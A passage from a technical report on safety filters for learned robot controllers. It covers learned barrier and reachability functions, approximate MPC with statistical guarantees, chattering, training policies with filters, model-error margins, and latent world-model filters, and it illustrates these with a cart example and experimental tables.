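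Didier and Zeilinger advise against training a network on the filter's corrections themselves, because the right correction can change abruptly. If a car heads straight for an obstacle, steering fully left and steering fully right may be equally good. A network whose output changes smoothly has to pass through the values in between, including the one that keeps the car going straight. *FAITH* (2026) nevertheless takes this approach for machines with many inputs, where searching for a correction at run time can take a lot of computation. Its network adds a correction directly to the proposed action, and training puts increasing weight on safety. The paper states that the result holds only "up to learning errors", so this guarantee is empirical too.

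Dallas and colleagues learn the HJ value with DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the equation that defines the value and so needs no grid. Their car has eight state variables, so a grid with 100 points per dimension would have 10¹⁶ points. DeepReach normally trains on states drawn at random, few of which lie near the edge of the safe set, where mistakes matter most.

To find more informative states, Dallas and colleagues calculate trajectories that touch the safety limit without crossing it. A car that barely stays on the track, for instance, is moving parallel to the edge when it touches it. They find points that meet this condition, follow the car's equations backwards in time from there, and include the resulting states in the training data.

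The new training data reduced the failure rate in simulation from 66% to 30% with the smaller of two networks and a short training run. Longer training narrowed the gap between the two sampling methods and brought the failure rate down to 8%. Predicting further ahead was harder. With a 6-second horizon, 36% of runs failed with the new training data, compared with 47% without it.

The filter was also tested on a real car on a closed oval course. A driver tried to race while the filter corrected the steering and motor torque, and the car stayed on the track throughout. On one bend the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the same inputs without the filter, the car left the track. The filter solved only a one-step problem, but it still slowed the car before the bends, from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second, because the network had learned the consequences of entering a bend too fast.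 Each decision took about 3 milliseconds.

This is good evidence that a policy can brake in time for a bend without planning at run time, but the guarantee is only empirical. Dallas and colleagues couldn't calculate the true safe set of a car with eight state variables, so they compared the safe sets from their networks with one from a larger network. Even in the closest match, the overlap was only 75% of the two sets' combined area.

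Learned functions are also unreliable in states unlike those in their training data. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) therefore train the filter to keep the machine away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. This makes errors less likely, but it can also block safe actions.

### Allowing for the network's errors

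A network that imitates a planner can run without a filter if the planner leaves enough room for errors. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues developed this approach for MPC in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller With Guarantees* (2018). They first designed a robust planner whose limits were tight enough to tolerate errors up to a certain size in every input. They then trained a network to imitate the planner and tested whether the network's error stayed within this tolerance.

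A test run starts from a random state and passes if the control input the network computes stays close enough to the planner's at every step. The machine is certain to respect its limits in any run that passes. But the engineer can test only some of the possible starting states, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

Hertneck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to turn the test results into a guarantee. If all n runs pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new run passes is at least

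1 − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

After 10,000 successful runs, an engineer can use Hoeffding's inequality to be 99% confident that at least 98.5% of new runs would pass. Raising that pass rate to 99.9% at the same confidence requires about 2.3 million runs. A sharper calculation for the case in which every run passes requires only about 4,600, but no finite number of runs is enough to establish a pass rate of 100%.

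The result also holds only if new runs start from the same distribution of states as the test runs. If the engineer tested mostly slow starts and the operator prefers fast ones, the percentage no longer applies. At run time, the method requires just one evaluation of the network, but the planner has to stay further from the limits, so it performs somewhat worse even when the network makes no error. A less accurate network requires a larger margin, and if the margin is too large, the planner may not find a plan.

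### Learning the filter's optimization problem

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the form of a predictive filter but learn its contents. For a linear machine, the filter's planning problem is a quadratic program with constraints of the form

H·y + W·x + c ≥ 0,

where x is the current state and y contains the planned inputs. Normally, an engineer calculates the matrices H and W and the vector c from the model and the limits. Yin and colleagues let a reinforcement learning program choose them. It receives a penalty when the machine violates a limit and when the filter changes the proposed input, and a bonus when the filter leaves the input almost unchanged.

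The learned problem has only 4 unknowns and 30 constraints. For a cart that balances a pole, the program has to learn only 270 numbers. The filter runs exactly ten solver iterations instead of solving the problem completely. Each iteration multiplies and adds, then replaces negative numbers with zero, as a ReLU does. The ten iterations therefore work like a network with ten similar layers, and training adjusts the problem so that ten iterations are enough.

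Yin and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations per decision on three simulated machines, and compared their filter with a standard predictive filter and an ordinary network trained by reinforcement learning:

| Machine | Standard filter | Ordinary network | Learned filter | Reduction from standard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1,040,000 | 84,500 | 21,200 | 49 times |
| Cart-pole | 2,170,000 | 86,600 | 59,900 | 36 times |
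| Four water tanks | 2,570,000 | 86,700 | 21,500 | 120 times |

These counts show that most of the standard filter's work is avoidable on small machines, but they don't measure how much faster the filter would run on a particular processor.

In 100 simulated runs per setting, the learned filter never violated a limit. In one test on the cart-pole, the standard filter violated a limit in 68% of steps, compared with 23% without any filter. Much of this is probably because the standard filter planned with a linearized model, while the simulation used the nonlinear one. The learned filter was trained on the nonlinear simulation, so its advantage over the standard filter is smaller than it seems.

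The four water tanks are a fairer comparison because their dynamics are linear. The standard filter never violated a limit there either, and it usually changed the proposed inputs less. Its total correction was about a quarter of the learned filter's with moderate noise in the proposals and about a third with strong noise.

The double integrator has the same equations as the cart in this report's example, with tighter limits. Under strong noise, the standard filter's solver reported that no plan existed. Yin and colleagues blame the limited horizon, which they say lets the system drift into states where the filter can't save it. But the noise affected only the proposed inputs, and recursive feasibility doesn't depend on them. The failure more likely comes from the starting state, the terminal set or the solver. A stored backup plan would have covered a solver error.

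Yin and colleagues also derive a certificate for the learned filter. An optimization program searches a given set for a state and a proposed input for which the filter would let the machine leave the set. If it proves that there is no such pair, the machine stays in the set forever. This proof would be deterministic, but their experiments do not fully meet its two conditions. It assumes that the filter solves the learned problem exactly, but the filter stops after ten iterations. It also assumes known, linear dynamics, whereas the filter learns without a model and the cart-pole is nonlinear. They report no completed proof for any of the three machines, so the evidence for the filter they tested is empirical.

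Yin and colleagues suggest running the solver to convergence when the filter is in use. Judging by the operation counts, the cart-pole filter could run about 360 iterations before it needed as many operations as the standard filter. However, training shaped the problem for a solver that runs ten iterations, so the converged filter would have to be tested or certified separately.

### Changes to the obstacles or limits

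Moving the wall from 10 to 9 changed one number in the cart's safety condition. If the wall moves to 7 when the cart is at p = 2 with v = 3, no method can prevent a collision, because even full braking takes the cart to 8. A guarantee can therefore cover only changes that reach the filter while a safe response is still possible.

A change in the brakes is harder to accommodate than a change in the wall's position. If the cart can reduce its speed by only 0.5 each second, then even with full braking it needs another 7.5 metres after the first second, but only five remain. The old formula would still allow an input of −1/3, so the engineer has to compute a new D. With a predictive filter, the engineer only has to change the input limit in the planning problem, because the terminal set, "at rest before the wall", remains valid.

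This advantage of the predictive filter depends on its terminal set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a terminal set computed for one environment may be invalid in another, because the set depends on the obstacles. For a CBF, an engineer can often insert an obstacle's new position into the formula, but must then check again that a permitted input exists in every state.

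With explicit MPC, the engineer can treat the wall's position as an additional state variable, as with the cart's limits. Each such variable adds a dimension to the regions and usually increases their number. If the wall's position isn't included as a variable, the program has to recalculate the regions when the wall moves. The same applies to a stored feasible set.

The learned functions are less flexible. Didier and Zeilinger's network takes only the race car's state as input, so the positions of the nine obstacles are fixed in its weights. If one of them moves, the network needs new data and training. This took 22 hours the first time, not counting the validation data. Dallas and colleagues' network likewise learned one track. In Yin and colleagues' filter, the limits are spread over the learned matrices, so they can't be adjusted by changing a single number. Hertneck and colleagues' percentage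 applies only to the limits used in the test runs.

An engineer can prepare a network for changing circumstances by including them in its input. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) trains a network on a library of tracks and ranges of two further parameters to learn the HJ value over a 12-second horizon. At run time, the filter evaluates many possible control inputs in a single pass through the network and applies the safe one closest to the proposed input. When the circumstances change, the filter only has to pass the new ones to the network. This works for changes that the engineer anticipated, but the training data doesn't cover tracks unlike those in the library. Even for familiar tracks, the guarantee depends on how accurately the network approximates the HJ value.

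Fast computers can also calculate a new safe set after a change. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) fills the free space between obstacles with connected boxes and computes safe sets from them. For scenes with 10 obstacles, this took 21 milliseconds on average. A robot could therefore update its sets almost 50 times a second if it had an up-to-date list of obstacles and an equally fast computer.

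*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) does something similar for HJ reachability, with a solver that recomputes the safe set on a graphics processor while the robot runs. The paper proposes using such a solver as a safety filter for learned policies, with a new safe set at every step. This would bring the look-ahead back to run time, but for a whole region of states instead of a single plan. The most direct test, which the paper leaves to future work, would compare a recomputed set, a precomputed set and a neural approximation on the same robot while the disturbances change during its mission.

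## Short-sighted corrections and their effect on performance

Most of the filters described so far change the current action as little as possible, whether they plan ahead or use a precomputed safety function. But the smallest change now can require larger changes later.

When the cart is at p = 2 with v = 3 and the policy proposes +1 at every step, the predictive filter returns −1/3, −1, −1 and −2/3. The first correction is as small as possible, but it leaves the cart moving so fast that it must then brake fully for two seconds. A filter that minimizes the sum of squared corrections over the next four steps starts braking at −3/4 and never has to brake harder.

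A one-step barrier filter can brake early too. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter in which a single parameter sets the balance between early corrections and late, aggressive ones. On the cart, γ plays this role. The table compares the three filters over six seconds, with each filter recalculating its action every second:

| What the filter minimizes | Inputs | Largest correction | Sum of squared corrections |
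|---|---|---|---|
| Current correction | −0.33, −1, −1, −0.67, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 14.6 |
| Corrections over four steps | −0.75, −0.75, −0.68, −0.48, −0.28, −0.08 | 1.75 | 13.9 |
| Current correction, with barrier condition and γ = 1/2 | −0.67, −0.75, −0.75, −0.71, −0.06, −0.03 | 1.75 | 14.0 |

The totals differ little because the cart can only brake. A drone could gain more from foresight, because a slight push to the side can take it past an obstacle if the push comes early enough.

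### Chattering

Short-sighted corrections can also cause chattering, rapid switching between the policy's own actions and the filter's corrections. Bastani's model predictive shielding, which replaces a rejected action with the backup policy's action, can chatter even on an open track. If the shield simulates three seconds of braking, it limits the cart to 3 metres per second. At that speed it rejects +1 and brakes fully, which slows the cart to 2. It then accepts +1, the cart returns to 3, and the cycle repeats.

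A predictive filter with N = 4 has the same speed limit but returns 0, the nearest safe action, so the cart keeps a steady speed. Predictive filters can still chatter on other machines. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) reports chattering on a simulated cart that balances a pole, although the filter's model was very accurate. A filter that considers only the current correction may let the pole lean almost to its limit before pushing back hard. After the push, the policy's own action is safe again and steers the pole back towards the limit.

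Chattering makes the machine move jerkily and perform its task less well. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, it also wears out actuators, and small fluctuations of the state near the edge of the safe set are enough to cause it. Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee. Engineers often measure a model's error in test runs, and if the inputs changed slowly in those runs, the error may be larger when chattering makes them change quickly.

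One remedy is to penalize changes in the input, as an earlier predictive filter for miniature race cars did, but this penalty also applies when the machine is far from its limits. If a policy moves a machine back and forth at high frequency, the filter dampens the movement even when it is safe.

### Minimizing several corrections at once

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead penalize future corrections. Their multi-step filter keeps the constraints of the ordinary predictive filter but minimizes

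w₀‖π(x̄₀) − u₀‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖π(x̄_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖²,

where π(x̄_j) is the action that the policy will probably propose j steps from now and M is the number of corrections the filter considers. With M = 1, this is the ordinary filter. The weights w_j can decrease with j, because forecasts further ahead are less reliable. In the experiments, each weight was 0.85 times the previous one.

The proof of recursive feasibility still holds, because it uses only the constraints. A poor forecast can therefore make the corrections worse but not unsafe.

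The filter forecasts the policy's proposals by simulating the policy on the model for M steps without corrections. The forecast is least reliable when the filter is about to intervene, because the correction takes the machine away from the simulated states. The method also requires a policy that the filter can run on simulated states. A human operator can't be run this way, so the filter needs some other approximation of the operator's behaviour.

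The filter was tested on a real Crazyflie drone. A simple linear controller tried to fly the drone back and forth over 1.5 metres to each side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres of the centre. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew five trials with each filter and measured chattering by how much the input changed from step to step:

| Filter | Rate of change of the input (m/s) | Total correction (m) | Largest correction (m) | Corrected steps, of 497 |
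|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 30.3 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| M = 1 with penalty on input changes | 15.9 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

With M = 10, the drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The filter made smaller corrections than the ordinary one but corrected more than twice as many steps. It starts correcting early, so it sometimes changes an action that is safe at that moment.

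In the simulations, solving the filter took about 7% longer with M = 2, 22% longer with M = 5 and 60% longer with M = 10. If the flexible arm's filter also took 60% longer, it would use 48% of the time saved by replacing the planner, instead of 30%. A larger M also makes the filter more like a planner. When M equals the horizon, every input in the plan affects the objective, as in MPC, and the filter becomes an MPC planner that follows the policy's predicted actions as closely as the limits allow.

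### Learning the cost of future corrections

A filter can avoid this extra planning if it learns in advance how much correction each state will require later. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, add such an estimate to a one-step barrier filter. They train a network W(x) to predict the smallest possible sum of squared corrections from state x onwards. If u_L is the policy's proposal and x' the next state, the filter looks for an input u that satisfies

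W(x') − W(x) + ‖u − u_L‖² ≤ η + δ,

where η is a fixed tolerance and δ ≥ 0 is a violation that the filter penalizes. With η = δ = 0, this means that the current correction must reduce the expected future corrections by at least its own cost.

The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, while δ can be as large as necessary. The network's estimates, however inaccurate, therefore cannot make the filter's problem infeasible or its chosen action unsafe. As with other barrier filters, this guarantee depends on the model and a valid barrier function.

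Adding up the condition over N steps also gives an upper limit on the total correction:

total correction ≤ W(x₀) − W(x_N) + N·η + sum of all δ.

An engineer can calculate this limit after a run without knowing how accurate the network is.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated drone that had to fly past two spheres. In one flight, the policy's first action satisfied the barrier condition, so the ordinary barrier filter left it unchanged. The new filter corrected it at a cost of 0.72, which reduced the estimated cost of future corrections by 0.70. Over the whole flight, the new filter's corrections had a total cost of 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary filter, and the drone cleared the spheres by 22 centimetres instead of 6.

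The table gives results for 100 starting states not used in training. The third filter minimizes the sum of corrections over a 15-step plan, much like the multi-step filter.

| Filter | Mean sum of squared corrections | Mean time (ms) | Slowest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 | 6.97 |
| Same filter with learned cost | 101.3 | 3.31 | 37.69 |
| 15-step filter | 83.8 | 24.97 | 81.32 |

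With the learned cost, the one-step filter achieved 85% of the 15-step filter's reduction in corrections and used 13% of its mean computing time. The learned cost still made the one-step filter about 11 times slower, because the filter has to search for an input that satisfies a nonlinear condition.

As with a fast policy, the planning happened beforehand. Autenrieb and colleagues trained the network on 7,619 states. For each state outside a region around the target where no more corrections are needed, a solver searched for the best 90-step plan. The resulting estimates apply to one policy and one arrangement of obstacles, so changing either requires new training data. The policy must also eventually stop proposing unsafe actions. If it proposes +1 forever, the cart needs a correction every second even after it has stopped at the wall, so the total cost is infinite.

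### Training the policy with the filter

Another way to reduce corrections is to train the policy while the filter is active, so that it learns from the results of the filtered actions.

The policy may not learn to avoid corrections from the reward alone. At p = 2 and v = 3, the filter changes the proposals 0, +0.5 and +1 all to −1/3, so the cart moves the same way and earns the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A penalty on the squared correction distinguishes the three proposals, because their squared corrections are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.78.

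Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies with a predictive filter, multiplying this penalty by a weight α and starting each practice run in a state from which the filter could find a plan. They compared these policies with others trained without the filter, some of which received a penalty for violating limits. On the simulated figure of eight, the highest possible return (the total reward for tracking the path) was 250.

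| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of the input, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |

Training with the filter made the flight smoother and improved the return compared with training without any penalty, but an ordinary penalty for violations had nearly the same effect. The last three returns in the "with filter" column differ by at most 4 points, while their standard deviations are about 14.

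The benefit was clearer during training. With the filter, the drone violated a limit in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% for the best policy trained without it. Some violations remained because the filter's limits were soft. In a comparison of the three changes to training, using all of them together reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed.

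The policy trained with α = 1 did very badly without the filter, so it had come to depend on the corrections. This is another argument against Zhou and colleagues' suggestion to omit the filter after training. A larger penalty made the policy less dependent on the filter, though still not safe without it.

On the real drone, the best policy trained with the filter had a 20% higher return than the policy trained without a penalty. Its return was only 1.4% higher than that of a policy trained with a violation penalty of 1, and its inputs changed 39% more. With α = 10, the inputs changed only 7% more, but the return was 2% lower. Training with the filter therefore gave no clear advantage in flight over a well-chosen penalty, although it greatly reduced violations during training.

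The policy also needs to know where the limits are. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, point out that a policy that cannot sense an obstacle acts the same whether the obstacle is to the left or right of the robot's hand, so no penalty can teach it to choose the correct side before the first correction. Their method gives the policy information from a barrier filter, including the distance to the most critical limit, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes in action would move the robot away. The policy also receives a record of recent corrections.

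In simulation, Mohnot and colleagues' method reduced the time spent violating limits by 91% for one pretrained policy and 21% for another, compared with training that only had the filter active. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, an operator had to stop five of ten trials with the comparison policy but none with the new policy. Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional guarantee, since their filter can relax its limits. The policy also depends more on the filter, because it now needs the filter's information as an input.

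### Whether filtering limits the best possible performance

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, explain that a policy trained without accounting for the filter is generally not guaranteed to be optimal once the filter is applied. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that filtering causes no loss of performance in the limit if the policy trains with a suitable filter and keeps using it afterwards.

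They assume a perfect filter, which passes every action that keeps the machine in its largest possible safe set and replaces every other action with a safe one. Let φ(x, a) be the filter's output for the proposal a, and Q(x, u) the best total reward the machine can expect after input u. Then

max over all proposals a of Q(x, φ(x, a)) = max over all safe actions u of Q(x, u).

The two sides are equal because the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it, and the filter blocks every unsafe one. The best filtered policy therefore earns as much as the best policy that never violates a limit. For the cart at p = 2 and v = 3, the policy can still choose any input from −1 to −1/3. If gentle braking earns more reward, the policy can learn from later rewards to propose −3/4 itself, and a one-step filter, which does not account for those rewards, will leave that action unchanged.

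The proof also assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The learning algorithm must converge to an optimal policy, but the theorem does not limit how long this takes, so action aliasing can slow training without contradicting the result. The theorem also does not rule out chattering if the reward does not account for jerky motion.

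A predictive filter meets these conditions only if its model is exact, its solver always finds the nearest safe action, and its horizon is long enough to accept every safe action. At its speed limit with N = 4, the cart takes more than five and a half minutes to reach a wall one kilometre away. With a perfect filter, it could accelerate for half the distance, brake for the other half and arrive in just over a minute. Training cannot remove this difference. If the filter otherwise behaves consistently, the same proof shows only that the policy can learn the best behaviour this filter permits.

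A filter that falls back on a stored plan may also return different actions for the same state and proposal, depending on the plan. The multi-step filter departs further from the assumptions because it can change safe actions and its forecasts change as the policy learns. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used M = 1 in training and M = 2 afterwards, but the theorem requires the same filter throughout.

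Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, using either a learned safety function or a filter that simulates a learned fallback policy for up to 100 steps. Neither filter optimizes a plan. The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, while the learned function allowed some. With both filters, the car's final return was at least as high as with two common learning algorithms that had no filter. This shows that filtering need not reduce performance in practice, but it does not directly test the theorem's main claim, because neither filter was known to be perfect and the return of the best safe policy was unknown.

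## Model error and learned world models

A predictive safety filter guarantees safety only for the system its model describes, and a real machine always differs from its model. Suppose the cart's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes. At p = 2 and v = 3, the filter still returns −1/3, which slows the real cart to 2.7 metres per second instead of 2.67. Even if the cart brakes fully from then on, it moves through positions 5, 7.7 and 9.5 and stops at 10.4 metres, 40 centimetres past the wall.

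Schoellig and colleagues describe safety analyses that treat model errors as disturbances of limited size or describe them with a probability distribution. Wabersich and Zeilinger combine the two approaches in their full filter by assuming that the error stays below a bound with a chosen probability.

### Tightening the limits along the plan

The full filter plans with the best available model but keeps each plan some distance from the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger scale every limit so that it has the form a(x) ≤ 1. At step i, the plan must then satisfy a(x_i) ≤ 1 − ε_i, where

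ε_i = ε · (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)).

ε is the share of the permitted range excluded at the plan's first step. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well some controller could steer the machine back to its planned path. Under that controller, each step reduces the deviation, in a suitable measure of distance, to at most √ρ times its previous size.

For their simulated pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and a horizon of 20 steps. This gives the following limits, with angles measured from the hanging position:

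| Step of the plan | Range given up | Largest angle | Largest torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 185° | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2% | 181.3° | 0.59 |
| 10 | 20% | 148.8° | 0.48 |
| 19 | 36% | 117.8° | 0.38 |

At step 20 of the plan, the terminal set shrinks by 38%, from 30 to 18.6 degrees on either side of the hanging position. The current state only has to respect the original limit, so the pendulum can still swing upright, but every plan has to lead away from the upright position quickly.

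The limits tighten at exactly the rate at which a deviation can shrink. A plan made now must stay below 0.940 at its step 3. One time step later, the same point is step 2 of the next plan, where the limit is 0.960. Model error may have pushed the machine off its path by up to 0.02, and at most 0.0198 of that remains after two steps of correction. Adding this to 0.940 gives 0.960, so the corrected old plan still satisfies the new limits. The same calculation works at every step, so a shorter plan always remains, as with an exact model. The correcting controller only has to exist, and the filter never computes it because the solver looks for a plan directly.

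Because of this safety margin, a longer horizon can make the filter more conservative. With the pendulum's values, the tightening reaches 100% at step 58, so a filter with that horizon would have no terminal set left. A machine that returns to its path faster loses less of its range to tightening. If ρ were 0.81, the tightening would never exceed 20% of the range, however long the horizon.

### Planning where the model is accurate

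A single error bound for all states has to cover the state where the model is least accurate. If a model is accurate near the hanging position and poor near the top, a bound large enough for the top would make the filter needlessly cautious near the hanging position.

Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore add a constraint that keeps plans in regions where the model is accurate enough. Their model estimates its uncertainty for each state and input, and the filter accepts only plans along which this uncertainty stays below a tolerance. For the pendulum, the standard deviations of the predicted angle and speed must sum to at most 0.02, and this limit tightens along the plan. When new data reduces the uncertainty in a region, the filter can plan through it without anyone having to redefine the set of trusted states.

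Their theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is a tolerable error ê > 0. If the model error stays below ê at every time step with probability p, and the filter finds a plan at the start, then the machine stays within its limits forever with probability at least p. Both probabilities apply to the machine's whole operation, not to each step separately.

In the proof, ê is the smallest of five bounds, which ensure that the corrected plan respects the limits on states, inputs, model uncertainty and the terminal set. Engineers can rarely calculate these bounds exactly, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest instead simulating the filtered machine from many random starting states with randomly drawn models, and reducing the tolerated error until every run satisfies the tightened limits.

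### The pendulum experiment

The pendulum's motor produces at most 0.6 newton metres, while holding the pendulum horizontal takes 0.74. The motor therefore cannot lift it directly and has to swing it back first, but only as far as −60 degrees. The learning policy applies full torque in one direction and then in the other, so the program had to learn only when to switch.

The program started with a little data from around the hanging position and updated the model after every 3.5-second practice run. It needed eight runs, only 28 seconds of practice in total, and had no violations in any of them. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

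The experiment shows that the filter can permit enough exploration for the program to learn. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose ε and ρ by random sampling, so nobody has shown that the pendulum's actual error lies below the theorem's ê. The model's uncertainty estimate may also be too low. The model predicts the pendulum's motion with powers of the angle, speed and torque up to the fifth, whereas the simulation uses a sine function. Schoellig and colleagues warn that this type of model, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident if the engineer chooses the wrong basis functions.

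### Recovering when no plan exists

A gust of wind or an underestimated model error can leave a machine in a state from which no plan satisfies every limit. The stored backup plan does not help either, because it starts from a different state.

Suppose the limit at p = 10 is a painted line instead of a wall, and a push leaves the cart at p = 2 with v = 4. Even under full braking, the cart stops at p = 12. An ordinary predictive filter cannot return a plan in this case, although braking and then reversing behind the line would clearly be sensible.

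Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a recovery mechanism that solves two planning problems at each step:

1. Find the plan with the smallest weighted total of limit violations, and record how much it violates each limit at each step.
2. Among the plans that violate the limits by no more than this, find the one whose first input is closest to the policy's proposal.

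If a plan without violations exists, the first problem returns zeros and the second is an ordinary safety filter. The input limits remain hard throughout, since a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque.

Permitting the smallest violation would not ensure that the machine recovers. Suppose the best plan exceeds a limit by 3 centimetres five steps from now. One step later, the rest of that plan exceeds it by the same 3 centimetres four steps from now. The total violation has not fallen, so it cannot be used to prove that the machine is getting safer. Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by making the limits slightly stricter at each later step of the plan. If the limits tighten by half a centimetre per step, the violation falls to 2.5 centimetres one step later, because the limit four steps ahead is looser than the limit five steps ahead. A control barrier function for the end of the plan has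 the same effect on violations of the terminal set.

The smallest total violation therefore falls from step to step, which makes it a control barrier function. Didier and Zeilinger later trained a network to approximate this function. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the machine starts within a certain region around the set of states with a violation-free plan, and no further disturbances occur, it converges to that set. They tested this on a simulated car that drives at about 5 metres per second and has to stay within 2 metres of a centre line. They started the car at the extreme points of the region, and it returned to the safe set every time.

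The theorem doesn't bound how long recovery takes, and the machine may violate its limits before it recovers. This is acceptable if it crosses a lane marking or exceeds a temperature limit with a safety margin, but not if it hits a wall.

The mechanism also requires a second optimization at every step. The first depends only on the current state, so the computer can solve it while the policy computes its proposal. But if the policy takes only a tenth of a millisecond, this overlap saves almost no time.

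### Latent safety filters

The filters above need a list of state variables and a formula for each limit. A robot lifting an open bag of sweets has neither, because its cameras cannot see where the sweets lie inside the bag, and "do not spill" is hard to write as g(x, u) ≤ 0.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the formulas with learned components. They do the following before the robot starts work:

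1. They record camera images and actions, including failures, and train a world model on them. Its encoder compresses the images into a latent state, a long list of numbers, and its transition model predicts the next latent state for a given action.
2. People mark the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A classifier then learns to give a negative margin to latent states that correspond to these images and a positive margin to others.
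3. A reinforcement learning program practises inside the world model. It learns the Hamilton-Jacobi value of each latent state and a safety policy that chooses the actions leading to the highest value.

At run time, the filter predicts the latent state one step ahead and computes its value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the safety policy's action. The filter does not look for the safe action nearest to the proposed one, so a correction can be larger than necessary. Nakamura and colleagues list this among the filter's limitations.

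The labels only have to identify failures that have already happened. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier recognized a failure at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over. The value function had already indicated at step 14 that their fall could no longer be prevented.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that has to avoid one obstacle, because they could calculate the true safe set for comparison. The latent filter used images and the car's heading to classify states. It classified 97.6% of them correctly and misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe. In a test of 250 starting states from which a perfect controller avoids the obstacle, the learned safety policy avoided it from 240, and a policy trained with the true state and dynamics avoided it from 246.

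They then trained a second world model on drives in which the car never turned right. The filter based on this model classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, so the gap in the data made the filter too cautious.

On a real Franka robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts with a bag of Skittles, 1,000 of them with random actions. They applied the filter to a policy that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag and therefore tended to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were of a single sweet. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

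The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two types of M&M's bag. Those bags are stiffer and their contents move differently, and the model underestimated the risk of a spill.

Nakamura and colleagues state that the implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, classifier and value function can all be wrong. Even a perfectly computed value function would be correct only relative to the robot's model and labels. Four spills in 15 attempts is a large improvement over 11, but the filter is still far from enforcing a hard constraint.

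### When the world model is confidently wrong

The M&M's bags raise the same problem as the poorly modelled parts of the pendulum's range, and one response is similar too. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use the world model's uncertainty to detect situations outside its training data. They train the filter to avoid these situations as well as known failures. They calibrate the uncertainty threshold on recorded examples using conformal prediction, a statistical method.

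Their filter, UNISafe, measures uncertainty by how much several learned predictors disagree. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that this measure can fail, because the predictors may all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal simulated a car that drives 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone that was absent from the training data. The predictors still agreed inside the zone, so UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

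The ACoFi filter, which checks whether the value function is consistent with its own predictions, also failed. It had learned its values from the same wrong model, so they could be consistent with each other and still be wrong for the actual road.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next prediction and searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. If even this state is safe enough, the robot carries out the proposed action.

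The filter adjusts the radius according to how often the error exceeds it, which counts as a miss. In the experiments, the target miss rate is 20% of steps. After a miss, the filter lowers the permitted miss rate by 4 percentage points, which tends to enlarge the radius, and after a hit it raises the rate by 1 point. An upper limit on the radius keeps the search close to latent states that could correspond to real images.

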